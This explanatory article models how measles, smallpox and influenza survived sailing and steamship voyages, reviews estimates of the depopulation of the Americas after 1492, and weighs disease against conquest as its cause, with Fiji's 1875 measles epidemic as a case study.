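The effect of crowding is harder to measure. Blackmore quotes a US Navy surgeon who in 1886 called a ship "a floating box sealed against the admission of water", and so against air as well. She also cites estimates that the R0 of the 1918 influenza was between 4 and 11 on the troopship *Boonah*, compared with 1.5 to 4 in towns. These figures suggest that everyone on board was exposed to the same germs, so each case caused more infections on a fuller ship. But on ships bound for Australia between 1850 and 1908, smallpox spread mostly to relatives, close colleagues and people who shared a bed or cabin, and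 a patient had a limited number of these contacts however full the ship was.

For real voyages, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith chose a compromise, in which R0 equals its value on land when there are 100 people on board and grows with the square root of the number:

R0 on board = R0 on land × √(people on board ÷ 100)

With the thesis's value of 15 for measles, this gives about 9.6 for the 41 people on Columbus's *Santa María*. If 5% of them (about two people) were susceptible, each case would infect about 0.5 others on average. For the slave ship *Diana*, which carried 443 people, the figure is about 32, or 1.6 new infections per case at the same 5% susceptibility. Measles would tend to die out on the *Santa María* and spread on the *Diana*, at least until it ran short of susceptible people.

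### What it gives for particular voyages

The estimates below all assume that one person on board was infected at departure and that 5% were susceptible. Every ship except the *Boonah* was a sailing ship.

| Ship and voyage | Days | People | Influenza | Measles | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Santa María*, Canary Islands to Bahamas, 1492 | 35 | 41 | below 0.1% | 24% | 24% |
| *Matthew*, England to North America, 1497 | 54 | 20 | below 0.1% | 2% | 4% |
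| *Sea Venture*, England to Bermuda, 1609 | 53 | 150 | below 0.1% | 32% | 16% |
| *Mayflower*, England to Massachusetts, 1620 | 66 | 127 | below 0.1% | 15% | 7% |
| *Diana*, West Africa to Curaçao, 1778 | 41 | 443 | below 0.1% | 67% | 35% |
| *Empress of China*, New York to Macao, 1784 | 184 | 34 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| *America*, convict ship to Australia, 1829 | 180 | 175 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% |
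| *Boonah*, South Africa to Australia, 1918 | 17 | 1,095 | 0.5% | 91% | 82% |

Smallpox was better able than measles to last through a crossing on the tiny *Matthew*, where hardly anyone was left to infect, so the length of a single illness mattered most. Measles lasted better than smallpox on the larger ships because it spreads more easily. Influenza did not last through any of the Atlantic sailing voyages in the table.

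Even with a 24% chance per ship, an introduction can become likely when many ships make the crossing. Suppose ten ships like the *Santa María* had sailed, each with one case of measles on board. Each would have had a 76% chance of arriving without the virus. The chance of all ten doing so is 0.76^10, or about 6%, which leaves about a 94% chance of at least one introduction.

That calculation assumes a case on every ship, and nobody knows how often ships sailed with one. If only one ship in twenty did (an invented figure), the chance per voyage would drop from 24% to about 1.2%. Ten voyages would then give an 11% chance of at least one introduction, and it would take about 190 to reach 90%. London has smallpox death records going back to 1664, but it is hard to estimate from such records how many people in a port were infected or immune at a given time. Adult crews may also have rarely brought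 measles on board, because most sailors who grew up where it was common would have had it as children.

The share of susceptible people is also uncertain, but later voyages provide some evidence. Paterson, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Historical data and modern methods reveal insights in measles epidemiology*, searched ship surgeons' logbooks from voyages from Britain to Australia and found five measles outbreaks recorded in enough detail to study. On the two ships where they could separate the age groups, 94% and 97% of adults appeared to be immune, but only 37% and 42% of children. The assumption that 5% of people aboard were susceptible therefore looks about right for a crew of adult men, at least in the nineteenth century, but too low for a ship carrying many families.

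It is also far too low for a new strain of influenza, to which few people would be immune. The *Boonah* had an influenza outbreak in 1918, despite its 0.5% in the table. This was not unusual. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* counts 79 ships with influenza cases on overseas voyages to Australia during that pandemic.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about crowding. Blackmore's thesis, which treated crowding differently and had other differences too, put the risk for the *Santa María* at 21% for measles and 35% for smallpox. The figures are best used to distinguish voyages that were plausible routes for an infection from those that were not. An introduction means only that somebody on board was still infected at landfall, and that person might have recovered without infecting anyone ashore.

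The dates of the first epidemics fit this picture of repeated chances. In *How disease really spread in the Americas* (Nautilus), the historian J. R. McNeill finds no big smallpox outbreak in the Americas until 1518 and no measles until 1531 or 1532. Smallpox took about 25 years of Atlantic voyages to become established there, and measles took about 40.

After that, smallpox could travel in much shorter stages. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes an outbreak in 1517, a year before McNeill's date, that spread from enslaved Africans on Hispaniola to the island's Indigenous people. It places the disease in Cuba in 1518, in Puerto Rico in 1519, and in Mexico in 1520, where it arrived with an expedition from Cuba that included an infected African slave. (The review also reports a smallpox epidemic on Hispaniola in 1507, which is hard to reconcile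 with McNeill's chronology.) One ocean crossing could therefore lead to epidemics across a whole region, including the mainland, without another case from Europe.

### The dispute over early influenza

Uzoigwe (2024), in *Christopher Columbus' flu was different to ours*, objected that these probabilities conflict with the historical evidence. He cited written accounts suggesting that an influenza pandemic around 1557 reached the Americas within weeks or months of reaching Europe, and early reports of measles and smallpox. He thought the model could be wrong because it relies on the behaviour of modern strains, and these viruses have had five centuries to evolve. The early crews were also all young men, whose infections may run a different course from the average. Finally, ships carried livestock, birds and rodents, which could have kept a virus circulating after it would have died out among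 the people on board.

In *Reply to Uzoigwe*, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024) answered that there is no conflict over measles and smallpox. Sixteenth-century crossings took about 35 to 70 days, and a risk of roughly 25% for the *Santa María* is compatible with well-documented arrivals. They were more sceptical about influenza, writing that modern scholars regard an outbreak in the Americas in the 1550s as uncertain and unsubstantiated. Many viruses can cause fever and a sore throat, and some of them last considerably longer in each patient than influenza and would have survived the crossing more easily.

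Their argument is stronger on measles and smallpox, since Uzoigwe treats a modest chance per voyage as a modest chance overall. Naval experience also supports them on influenza. In a 1921 report that Blackmore reproduces, a British naval surgeon wrote that the 1918 influenza ran its course aboard ships in ten days to three weeks, even though battleships often had crews of over a thousand. Columbus's crossing lasted five weeks, longer than these outbreaks.

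Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith left animals out of the model for simplicity, which is a more serious problem. Influenza infects birds and pigs, so livestock on board could have been a second population of hosts. The model therefore can't exclude an early arrival of influenza by that route, and nobody has yet worked out how much difference animals would make. They accept that many of their inputs are poorly known, including how the viruses of the time behaved, and plan to test the model against ships' medical logs.

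### Steam, faster sailing ships and the Pacific

Much of the Pacific escaped measles and smallpox for centuries after they reached the Americas. California had its first region-wide outbreaks of measles in 1806 and smallpox in 1838. Smallpox reached Hawai'i in 1853, and measles reached Fiji in 1875 and Tonga in 1893.

Distance is the most obvious explanation. As late as the mid-nineteenth century, a voyage from Britain to Australia could take three to four months under sail, and earlier ones often took longer. According to the table, the *America*, with 175 people on board for 180 days, had almost no chance of delivering any of the three diseases. Measles did get on board in 1829, but according to the surgeon's log, only six people fell ill and the outbreak was over in 41 days. On the emigrant ship *Garrow* in 1838, measles infected 43 people and lasted 38 days of a 116-day voyage.

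Smallpox's arrival in Australia in 1788 fits the model less well, because voyages from Britain were at their longest then. The disease did not return until 1829. The model covers only direct spread between people, and related viruses can survive on surfaces for weeks, so contaminated cloth or other goods could have carried the virus. However, during the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the World Health Organization traced only a small minority of outbreaks to objects.

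Measles reached Australia only around 1850, and Paterson and colleagues attribute the timing to changes in who travelled as well as how fast. Fast new sailing ships called clippers cut the journey from about 180 days to under 100 and carried as many as 1,000 passengers. The gold rush brought 370,000 immigrants in 1852 alone. That year the authorities also lifted the limits on how many children an assisted family could bring, which put more susceptible people on each ship. On two emigrant ships in 1876, the *Trevelyan* and the *Duntrune*, measles lasted more than 70 days of an 84-day voyage, and the *Trevelyan* still had cases on arrival.

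Steam shortened many voyages much further. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith used records of ships arriving in San Francisco between June 1850 and June 1852, during the California gold rush. The typical voyage from Panama took 63 days by sail and 20 by steam. The typical sailing ship on that route brought 53 passengers and the typical steamer 196, with as many as 1,050 on one voyage. Steamers from Panama also arrived 116 times in those two years, so an infection had many more chances to get through. (On the much longer route from New York, the nine steamers in Blackmore's thesis typically took 180 days, longer than the sailing ships.)

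If one person on board had been infected, a steamer that brought 420 passengers from Panama in 18 days would have had an 81% chance of introducing measles and a 75% chance of introducing smallpox, according to the model. The sailing ship *Sir Charles Napier*, which took 90 days with 211 passengers, would have had chances of 16% and 6%. That ship did have an outbreak of "measles, dysentery, and fever", which lasted about three weeks. Thirty-six passengers died, the last of them 54 days into the voyage, and the measles had apparently died out well before the ship reached San Francisco. The steamer *Gold Hunter* arrived in 1851, after 29 days at sea, with one active case of smallpox. The model gives that outcome a 42% chance. Both ships' outcomes are consistent with the model, though two ships are too few to validate it.

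By about 1900, the Atlantic was hardly an obstacle to smallpox. Brabin (2020) notes in *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* that fast steamers crossed in under six days, while smallpox takes roughly seven to seventeen days to cause symptoms. A sailor could catch it in Boston and land in Liverpool before he felt ill, so the virus could cross without infecting anyone else on the way. By September 1902, eleven ships had brought infected seamen from Boston to Liverpool.

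### The number of people on board

The number of passengers could greatly affect the risk of carrying an infection across an ocean, even on ships that sailed at similar speeds. The *George Pollock* sailed from Hong Kong to San Francisco in 56 days with 47 passengers. The *Iowa* took 54 days with 377 passengers, probably Chinese migrants bound for the goldfields. With one measles case on board at departure, the estimated risk of the infection reaching San Francisco was 4% for the *George Pollock* and 61% for the *Iowa*. For smallpox, the risks were 5% and 22%. The *Catalpa* made the same trip in 60 days in 1852, the same year as the *Iowa*, carrying rice, rope, other cargo and one passenger.

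These figures understate the effect of the number of people on board, because a ship with more people was also more likely to set out with an infected person. Suppose that one in every thousand people who embarked had measles. The *Santa María*, with 41 people, would have had about a 4% chance of sailing with a case, and the *Diana*, with 443, about a 36% chance. Combining these chances with those figures gives the *Santa María* about a 1% chance of bringing measles ashore and the *Diana* about a 24% chance. The *Diana* had about eleven times as many people, but its overall risk was about 24 times as high.

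Sailing ships allowed measles and smallpox to cross the Atlantic, but how often the diseases crossed depended heavily on what people used the ships for. A few dozen explorers, most of them probably immune, were unlikely to carry a crowd disease across the ocean. Settlers with children were more likely to carry one, as were hundreds of captives packed below deck. Slave traders made voyages with captives routine, and they bought captives in places where smallpox was circulating. *In arms and on slides*, a study of smallpox vaccination in Brazil and Angola, cites evidence that the disease was both endemic and epidemic on Africa's west coast throughout the seventeenth century.

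Ancient DNA provides some direct evidence that ships carried viruses across the Atlantic. *How infectious diseases arrived in the colonial Americas* (Pimenoff and Houldcroft, 2021) discusses remains from two burial sites in Mexico City, including one at a hospital that treated Indigenous people during an epidemic in 1576. Researchers found parvovirus B19 in three people and hepatitis B in a fourth. The parvovirus strain resembled one that now occurs sporadically in Africa and is extremely rare in Europe and the Americas. The researchers also found it in an Indigenous person, which suggests that it had spread locally. An African origin is likely but not certain, because the sample is small and other researchers have found the same strain in the bones of northern European soldiers from the Second World War. Neither virus is a crowd disease on the scale of smallpox, but their presence in Mexico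 suggests that slave ships brought infections that European settlers might not have.

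## How many people died, and how quickly

By 1600, eighty years after smallpox reached Mexico, the Indigenous population of the Americas had probably fallen by tens of millions. The best-known estimate is about 55 million, roughly a tenth of everyone alive in 1500. But estimates of the population before 1492 differ more than tenfold, and if the lowest is right, the fall was only about half a percent of humanity. The decline also took more than a century, so the average loss per decade was less than a tenth of the total.

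### Estimating a population that nobody counted

No census from before 1492 survives. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, nearly fifty years after the Spanish arrived and after several major epidemics. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods researchers have used to estimate earlier populations from such late records.

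Many population estimates start from records of tribute, a tax that towns paid to the colonial authorities. Suppose a town delivered 400 lengths of cloth a year, one for each household that paid. The town had 1,600 inhabitants if households averaged four people and nobody was exempt, but 4,000 if they averaged six and 40% of people were exempt. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook used tribute records to estimate that central Mexico had 25.3 million people in 1519. In 1980, Zambardino examined the uncertainties in their method and got a range of 2.2 to 28 million.

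The anthropologist Henry Dobyns estimated the original population of the Americas by working backwards from its low point. He assumed that the population had fallen by the same factor elsewhere as in well-documented places, such as the Valley of Mexico. He multiplied the low point of 4.5 million by 25 to get about 112 million. Multiplying by 10 would give 45 million. The result depends almost entirely on a ratio from a few places, where the epidemics may have been unusually severe.

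Archaeologists estimate past populations by counting houses, pottery or patches of soil that people enriched, and then have to judge how many of the houses were occupied at the same time. They may also assume that a region had the same population density as a better-studied one with a similar environment. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* (Hirst, Singarayer and colleagues, 2025) gives the first well-supported population range for a society in Amazonian Bolivia that built hundreds of large mounds. That society flourished between about 400 and 1400, so the range is evidence of how many people the land could support, but it can't simply be added to a total for 1492.

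The lowest well-known estimate of the population of the Americas before contact is about 8.4 million, published by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber in 1939. It is almost certainly too low, because he treated later counts as a fair guide to the earlier population and so allowed for few deaths before officials began counting. In 1992 the geographer William Denevan combined regional estimates to reach 54 million, and he put the population in 1600 at 5.6 million.

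The historian David Henige is the best-known critic of the high counts. He criticized Cook and Borah's estimate that Hispaniola had 8 million people in 1492. He objected to the number of dependants they assumed for each worker, to their assumption that the population fell along a smooth curve between 1492 and 1496, and to their use of a disputed tribute count from 1496. Such errors multiply, so three assumptions that are each 50% too high produce an estimate more than three times the true number. Henige's objections are good reasons to distrust the highest numbers, but they don't establish a very low one. Koch and colleagues list him among those who cite a total of about 40 million for the hemisphere.

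### The estimate of 60 million

Koch and colleagues tried to settle the matter by pooling the published estimates. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 119 estimates of the population before contact and sorted them into seven regions.
2. They added up one estimate from each region, and repeated this for every possible combination, about 2 × 10^28 in all. (A mathematical shortcut made this feasible.)
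3. They took the middle value, 60.5 million. Half of the combinations lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

A second method, which drew combinations at random, gave 64.1 million. Mexico and the Inca territory account for most of the total, with commonly accepted estimates of around 20 million each.

They could not repeat this for the population after the epidemics, because they found only seven regional estimates, none of them for Amazonia. Instead they used 6 million, the median of published totals for the whole hemisphere in 1600. Subtracting that from 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90%, with a range of 39.0 to 72.4 million. *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), the researchers' own account for general readers in The World, gives 56 million, which is the number most people quote. The difference of 1.5 million is very small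 compared with the range.

That range describes how much the published estimates disagree, and the true number could easily lie outside it. Koch and colleagues included every study without judging its quality, and several estimates for Hispaniola go back to a single report by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas. They also combined the regions as if errors in one were unrelated to errors in another. A method that gives too high a number for Mexico probably does the same for Peru, so the real uncertainty is wider.

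The estimates may also be biased upward. *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* points out that when a quantity has a plausible minimum but no obvious maximum, people with big imaginations pull the numbers up. Taking the median limits the influence of a few extreme guesses, but it doesn't help if most of the estimates are too high.

The estimated loss also depends on the population in 1600. Published population estimates for the seventeenth century range from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and using the highest would reduce the loss to about 46 million.

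Finally, 54.5 million is the fall in population, which only roughly matches the number of deaths. Part of the fall came from lower birth rates amid famine and social breakdown. But children born between epidemics replaced some of the dead, so more people may have died than the net fall. Most accounts, including that of Koch and colleagues, treat the two numbers as the same, and the calculations below do too because there is no better estimate.

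### What DNA, radiocarbon and ice cores add

Geneticists can detect a past population collapse in the DNA of living people. Two people who share a long identical stretch of DNA probably have a recent common ancestor, and such stretches are more common when everyone descends from a small group. Geneticists use this sharing to calculate an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same pattern. The effective size is usually far smaller than the actual number of people.

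Castro e Silva, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary history and unique genetic diversity of Indigenous Americans*, sequenced 128 genomes from 45 Indigenous populations in eight Latin American countries. They found a widespread drop in effective population size after European contact, strongest in northern Mexico. Populations in western South America and the Chaco, a lowland region east of the Andes, later recovered. An earlier analysis, *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives*, put the average fall over the last 20 generations at about 90%. The fall was 59% on the Pacific coast of South America and more than 99% among speakers of Uto-Aztecan languages in Mexico.

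This 90% measures something different from the 90% that Koch and colleagues calculated, so it doesn't confirm their figure. Colonisation broke many societies into small, isolated groups in which people often married relatives, which would lower the effective size even if nobody died. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a study of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, that found a smaller fall of about 50% in the effective number of women around 500 years ago. The DNA is good evidence that the collapse was severe and widespread, but it gives little indication of how many millions of people died.

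DNA evidence suggests that the Caribbean had far fewer people before Columbus than the highest counts, such as the 4 million Las Casas reported for Hispaniola. Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, studied DNA from islanders who lived before Columbus. They found many pairs of cousins among fewer than 100 men, including some pairs from different islands, which would be unlikely in a large population. According to *New details emerge about early humans in the Caribbean*, they estimated the combined population of Hispaniola and Puerto Rico at about 10,000 to 50,000 shortly before Europeans arrived.

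The genetic estimate may be too low, since a Spanish count in 1508 found 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola after sixteen years of losses. But even the middle of the published range for the whole Caribbean, 300,000 to 500,000, is far below Las Casas's number. Correcting the Caribbean estimate barely changes the 60 million total because the islands contribute so little to it. The estimates for Mexico may be similarly exaggerated, which would matter more, and nobody has made a comparable genetic estimate there.

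Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated objects from each period as a rough guide to population, because more people leave behind more hearths, bones and textiles. The Desert Research Institute's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* (2025) describes an analysis of the continental United States, which found that the population peaked around 1150, declined, recovered briefly before 1500 and fell sharply after Europeans arrived. Science (2025) reports that the population fell by at least 30% between 1150 and 1500. The likely causes of that decline include drought, disease, war and emigration. Populations around the Great Lakes and in New England and California held steady until after European contact.

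This kind of evidence tracks relative changes, so it can't replace the estimate of 60 million. But it does show that a population estimate based on a city's houses at its height could be centuries out of date for 1492. It is also a reason not to assume that contact caused the whole decline from the peak in North America.

Ice cores are better evidence of the timing of the deaths than of their number. Koch and colleagues estimated that forest and other wild vegetation grew back on 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland and absorbed enough carbon dioxide to help cool the planet. They pointed to an Antarctic ice core in which carbon dioxide drops suddenly around 1610. In *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (2024), King, Bauska and colleagues measured another core and concluded that the sudden drop was probably an artefact of a few bad values.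 They found a gradual decline from 1516 to 1670, which fits computer scenarios in which people abandoned a great deal of land.

A natural cooling may have contributed to that decline. More importantly, the scenarios that King and colleagues compared assume similar population losses and differ mainly in how much land each person used. Those that assume about 7 hectares per person fit the ice-core record, while those that assume 0.5 do not. Koch and colleagues used about 1 hectare. Fewer people using more land would leave the same trace in the ice, so the cores support a large, drawn-out abandonment of farmland but don't establish how many people had farmed it.

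### The main epidemics

The table gives rough figures for the share of people who died in some of the best-known epidemics. The Caribbean figures come from *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* and the rest from Koch and colleagues.

| Date | Place | Disease | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1517–18 | Hispaniola | Smallpox | About a third |
| 1518–19 | Cuba and Puerto Rico | Smallpox | About half |
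| 1520 | Mexico | Smallpox | 30–50% |
| Late 1520s | Inca territory | Smallpox | 30–50% |
| 1545–48 | Mexico | Cocoliztli, a disease of disputed cause | 80% |
| 1585–91 | Former Inca territory | Smallpox and measles | 30–60% |
| 1830s | Northwestern United States | Malaria | 87% |

A series of epidemics could have killed 90% of the hemisphere's population, though no single one did. If each new disease kills 30% of the people still alive, 70% survive the first, 49% survive the first two, and about 6% survive eight (0.7^8 = 0.058). Koch and colleagues list eight major diseases that reached the Americas and argue that repeated losses on this scale explain the total. The calculation assumes that the population doesn't recover between epidemics, which is more plausible where war, forced labour and hunger kept birth rates low. There is a separate dispute about how many of the deaths were due to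 disease itself.

The Mexican figures are hard to reconcile. If Mexico had 20 million people in 1519, a loss of 30–50% would leave 10 to 14 million, and a further loss of 80% would leave 2 to 2.8 million. The 1568 census implies about 2.7 million for central Mexico. The two epidemics would therefore account for almost the whole decline, leaving few deaths to attribute to the measles that arrived in the 1530s or to any other cause. Either at least one of the percentages is too high or Mexico had more than 20 million people in 1519.

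The decline also came at very different times in different regions. The Maya population of Guatemala fell by an estimated 62–79% within 30 years of contact. The population of the Inca heartland fell from perhaps 9 million to about 670,000 by 1620, although parts of coastal Peru lost only about 10% at first. In the Jemez area of what is now New Mexico, archaeologists found that the population fell by 87% between 1541 and 1640. Much of North America probably had its worst epidemics in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and Dobyns placed the population's low point there in the 1930s. Stopping the count at 1600 is convenient, but depopulation was still under way in much of the north at that time.

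### The pace of the decline

The world had about 500 million people in 1500, so a loss of 56 million was 11.2% of the world's population. Over the 108 years from 1492 to 1600, the loss averaged about 1.04% of humanity per decade. Some estimates of that population are as low as 430 million, which would raise the total loss to 13% and the average to 1.2% per decade.

The next table shows the same calculation for four estimates of the population before contact, assuming that 6 million people remained in 1600 and that the world had 500 million people in 1500.

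| Estimate | Population in 1492 | Loss by 1600 | Share of humanity | Average per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 2.4 million | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Often-cited middle figure | 40 million | 34 million | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Dobyns | 112 million | 106 million | 21% | 2.0% |

The bottom row probably overstates the share, because a world with 112 million people in the Americas would have had more than 500 million in total. In the top row, Kroeber's low starting population requires a low rate of loss. A 90% loss would leave fewer than a million people in the hemisphere in 1600, but central Mexico alone had 1.5 million at its lowest point, around 1650.

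The deaths were also spread unevenly over the 108 years used for the average. The great epidemics on the mainland began only in 1520. If all 56 million deaths occurred between then and 1600, the average rises to 7 million per decade, or 1.4% of humanity.

The smallpox epidemic of 1520 could by itself have killed more than 1% of humanity. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics* puts Mexico's population at 25 million and the smallpox deaths at 5 to 8 million within six months, which is 1.0–1.6% of humanity. If Mexico had only about 5 million people, as the lowest estimates suggest, a loss of 30–50% would be 1.5 to 2.5 million deaths, or at most 0.5% of humanity. Whether 1% of the world's people died in any decade of the depopulation depends heavily on how many people lived in Mexico, which is one of the least certain numbers in the subject.

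The Second World War killed a smaller share of humanity than the depopulation of the Americas did, but at a faster rate. The World puts the war's toll at 80 million people, about 3% of humanity, which is less than a third of the share lost in the Americas. Because the war lasted only six years, it killed people at about five times the average rate of the American depopulation.

### Deaths outside the Americas

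Crowd diseases also killed enormous numbers of people in Europe, Asia and Africa, but historians can't date most of those deaths. The exceptions are deaths in sudden epidemics in places where many adults had never had the disease. Smallpox killed about 30% of Japan's population between 735 and 737, and 20–25% of Iceland's between 1707 and 1709. Iceland's population was below the critical community size, so a generation could grow up without immunity between outbreaks.

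The Black Death was larger, killing 30–50% of Europeans between 1347 and 1351. Even if Europe had only 50 million people, a 30% death rate means 15 million deaths, at least 3% of a world population of under 500 million. Plague is a less clear example of an epidemic from animal domestication and ocean shipping, because it persists in rodents and reached Europe before three-masted ships existed.

Where smallpox was always present, most people caught it as children, and deaths came at a fairly steady rate. Hardly any figures exist for Africa.

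The best-known estimate of this steady toll is that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. This is a rough extrapolation, because most cases went unreported. The last natural case occurred in 1977, so the estimate implies about 39 million deaths per decade, during a period when the world's population grew from 1.6 billion to more than 4 billion. With a typical population of 2.5 billion, that is about 1.6% per decade. This is higher than the average rate for the American depopulation, yet few people would name smallpox among the great catastrophes of the twentieth century. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the first counts deaths and the second measures a net fall in population.

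Such a toll is easy to miss because births can replace the people who die. In a population of 100,000 with 3,000 births a year, smallpox that killed one child in ten would cause 300 deaths a year. Over 108 years that would be 32,400 deaths, nearly a third of the number of people alive at any one time. If births kept up with deaths from all causes, the population would never fall, and a historian searching its records for a sudden drop would not find one.

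## Whether disease or conquest killed most people in the Americas

Infections were probably the immediate cause of most deaths as the population of the Americas collapsed. But smallpox and measles arrived alongside war, slavery and the seizure of land, which left people hungrier, more exhausted and less able to raise children. Historians disagree about how much the new diseases alone would have reduced the population. The most useful evidence comes from places where an epidemic struck without much conquest, or where conquest came before the epidemics.

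### The virgin-soil account

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the disease explanation its modern form in 1976, when he described the victims of virgin-soil epidemics as "immunologically almost defenseless". The strongest version assumes only that Indigenous Americans had missed the childhood infections that most European adults had already survived, not that they had weaker bodies.

In Europe, parents who were already immune could nurse their sick children. In a town in the Americas where nobody had caught the disease before, people of all ages fell ill within weeks of one another. Hardly anyone could fetch water, cook or bring in the harvest, so some people died who would have survived with simple care. Many of these infections also kill a larger share of adults than of children, and the town depended on its adults for food.

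Iceland's smallpox epidemic of 1707 involved no conquest. David S. Jones's *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) puts the toll at 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year, or 36%, while other estimates give 20–25%. The higher figure is within the range usually given for Mexico in 1520, and Icelanders were Europeans, so an unusual genetic weakness is an unlikely explanation for such a high death rate.

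Epidemics also killed some Native Americans before any colonist ruled them, so forced labour under colonial rule can't explain those deaths. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, regards it as well documented that smallpox reached the Andes before Francisco Pizarro's troops did. Captain John Smith found the New England coast well inhabited in 1614. In 1619, a year before the *Mayflower* landed, another English captain found settlements there empty.

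Popular versions often add a genetic claim, for which the evidence is much weaker. Jared Diamond wrote in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that the victims had neither immune nor genetic resistance, because natural selection had not yet favoured people who could survive Old World germs. The geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among isolated Yanomami communities in the Amazon in 1968 and found many deaths but no sign of inborn susceptibility. Francis Black, who used island records to show how large a population measles needs to persist, found that the Yanomami and other isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and several vaccines.

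Black suggested another way genes might matter. Measles can adapt to the immune system of the person it infects, and it may do more harm if the next person's immune system is very similar. Indigenous Americans have less variety than other populations in some of the genes involved. Jones considers this plausible but speculative, and doubts that anyone will ever measure the genetic contribution, because the populations had mixed for five hundred years before scientists could study them properly. Crosby himself did not rely on inherited weakness, and listed hunger and social breakdown among the causes of the deaths.

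### The case against germs alone

The historian Andrés Reséndez infers from licences for slaving expeditions that the Spanish on Hispaniola ran short of Indigenous workers before the smallpox epidemic of 1518. In a passage from *The Other Slavery* reproduced by the blog Far Outliers (2025), he reports that the number of licences royal officials issued grew steadily from 1514 to 1517, when too few Taíno remained on the island to mine the gold the Spaniards wanted. Licences fell suddenly in 1518, as smallpox spread through the Caribbean, and jumped in 1519 as slavers set out to replace the workers who had died.

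The growth in licences before 1518 is good evidence that something other than the 1518 smallpox epidemic had already destroyed much of the island's workforce. Overwork, hunger and violence are the obvious candidates. An earlier, poorly recorded infection could also have contributed, since influenza may have crossed with the ships' livestock. The jump in 1519 shows that an epidemic on one island led to slave raids on others. But the Caribbean held only a small part of the hemisphere's people, so Hispaniola is better evidence of how a society could collapse than of what killed most people in the Americas.

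Jones mainly argues that the same diseases had very different results in different places. By 1571 the Peruvian highlands had lost about 71% of their pre-contact population, and the nearby coast had lost about 98%. Jones thinks such large differences among similar peoples most likely reflect social conditions.

Altitude complicates that inference. In Peru, Ecuador and central Mexico, Newson reports heavier losses on the coast than in the highlands. Malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases spread more easily in warm lowlands, so part of the difference may be biological. Comparisons within one region are more useful. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spanish colonised heavily, died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu, although isolation would also have protected Tipu from some infections.

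Death rates among soldiers are stronger evidence that hardship makes familiar diseases more deadly. In the American Civil War, measles killed more than 20% of the soldiers who caught it, and smallpox killed nearly 40% of the Union troops who caught it. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, 40% of soldiers with measles died. These men came from populations that had lived with both diseases for centuries, so crowding, exhaustion and poor food could produce death rates as high as those many writers attribute to a lack of immunity.

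*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, extends the argument across North America. UBC Press's summary of the book lists genocide, forced labour and displacement among the other causes of the decline. Decker (2017) writes in her review that Kelton argues colonial violence and war did more than smallpox to reduce the Cherokee population. Debra Martin makes a similar case for the peoples of the Southwest.

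The book's examples come mostly from what is now the United States, and its one chapter on Mexico does not directly discuss disease. William Denevan estimated, in figures Newson reproduces, that North America had 7% of the hemisphere's people in 1492, compared with 32% in Mexico and 29% in the Andes. So even if Kelton is right about the Cherokee, infections could still have caused most of the deaths in the hemisphere.

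### Measles in Fiji, 1875

Fiji is the closest case to a new disease arriving without a violent conquest. Its leading chiefs had ceded the islands to Britain in 1874, without a British invasion or a system of forced labour like the Spanish one. The most powerful chief, Cakobau, then visited Sydney and caught measles. *Pacific Island Societies* (2016) says one of his sons fell ill on the 19-day voyage home aboard HMS *Dido*. The new colony had no quarantine procedure, and Fijians boarded the ship to welcome Cakobau and escorted his party ashore.

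In late January, 69 high chiefs and hundreds of their followers gathered to hear an explanation of the cession. They then went home to every part of the islands, some of them already infected. Measles spread through Fiji from February to June and killed an estimated fifth to a quarter of the population. Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Fiji and measles* puts the deaths at a third, or about 40,000 people. It also quotes a description of graves left half dug because nobody had the strength to finish them. Some of the disagreement may be about the size of the population, since 40,000 is a third of 120,000 but a quarter of 160,000.

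W. Squire, who studied the measles outbreak in Fiji, blamed a lack of food and care and saw no need to suppose that Fijians were especially susceptible. Critics of the virgin-soil account cite him, but his findings count only against the genetic version. They fit Crosby's version well, since Fijians lacked care largely because so many were ill at once. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* reports that later measles epidemics in Fiji killed progressively smaller shares of those who caught the disease, and genes could hardly have changed so quickly.

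Measles also weakens the immune system for some time, so other infections can kill people who have survived it. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* concludes that this effect is consistent with the death rate on Rotuma, an island north of Fiji, in 1911. Dysentery or pneumonia could therefore cause many of the deaths in a measles epidemic, and survival would depend heavily on clean water and nursing.

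Fiji is an imperfect test because a hurricane in 1875 made the outbreak worse and the meeting about British rule helped to spread the virus. Still, the death toll is similar to that of other first epidemics. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* examined 117 outbreaks from roughly the last century, most often of measles or influenza. The median outbreak killed 18% of a community within a year, but death tolls ranged from under 1% to 97%. Survival improved quickly after the first contacts, as people gained immunity and better care.

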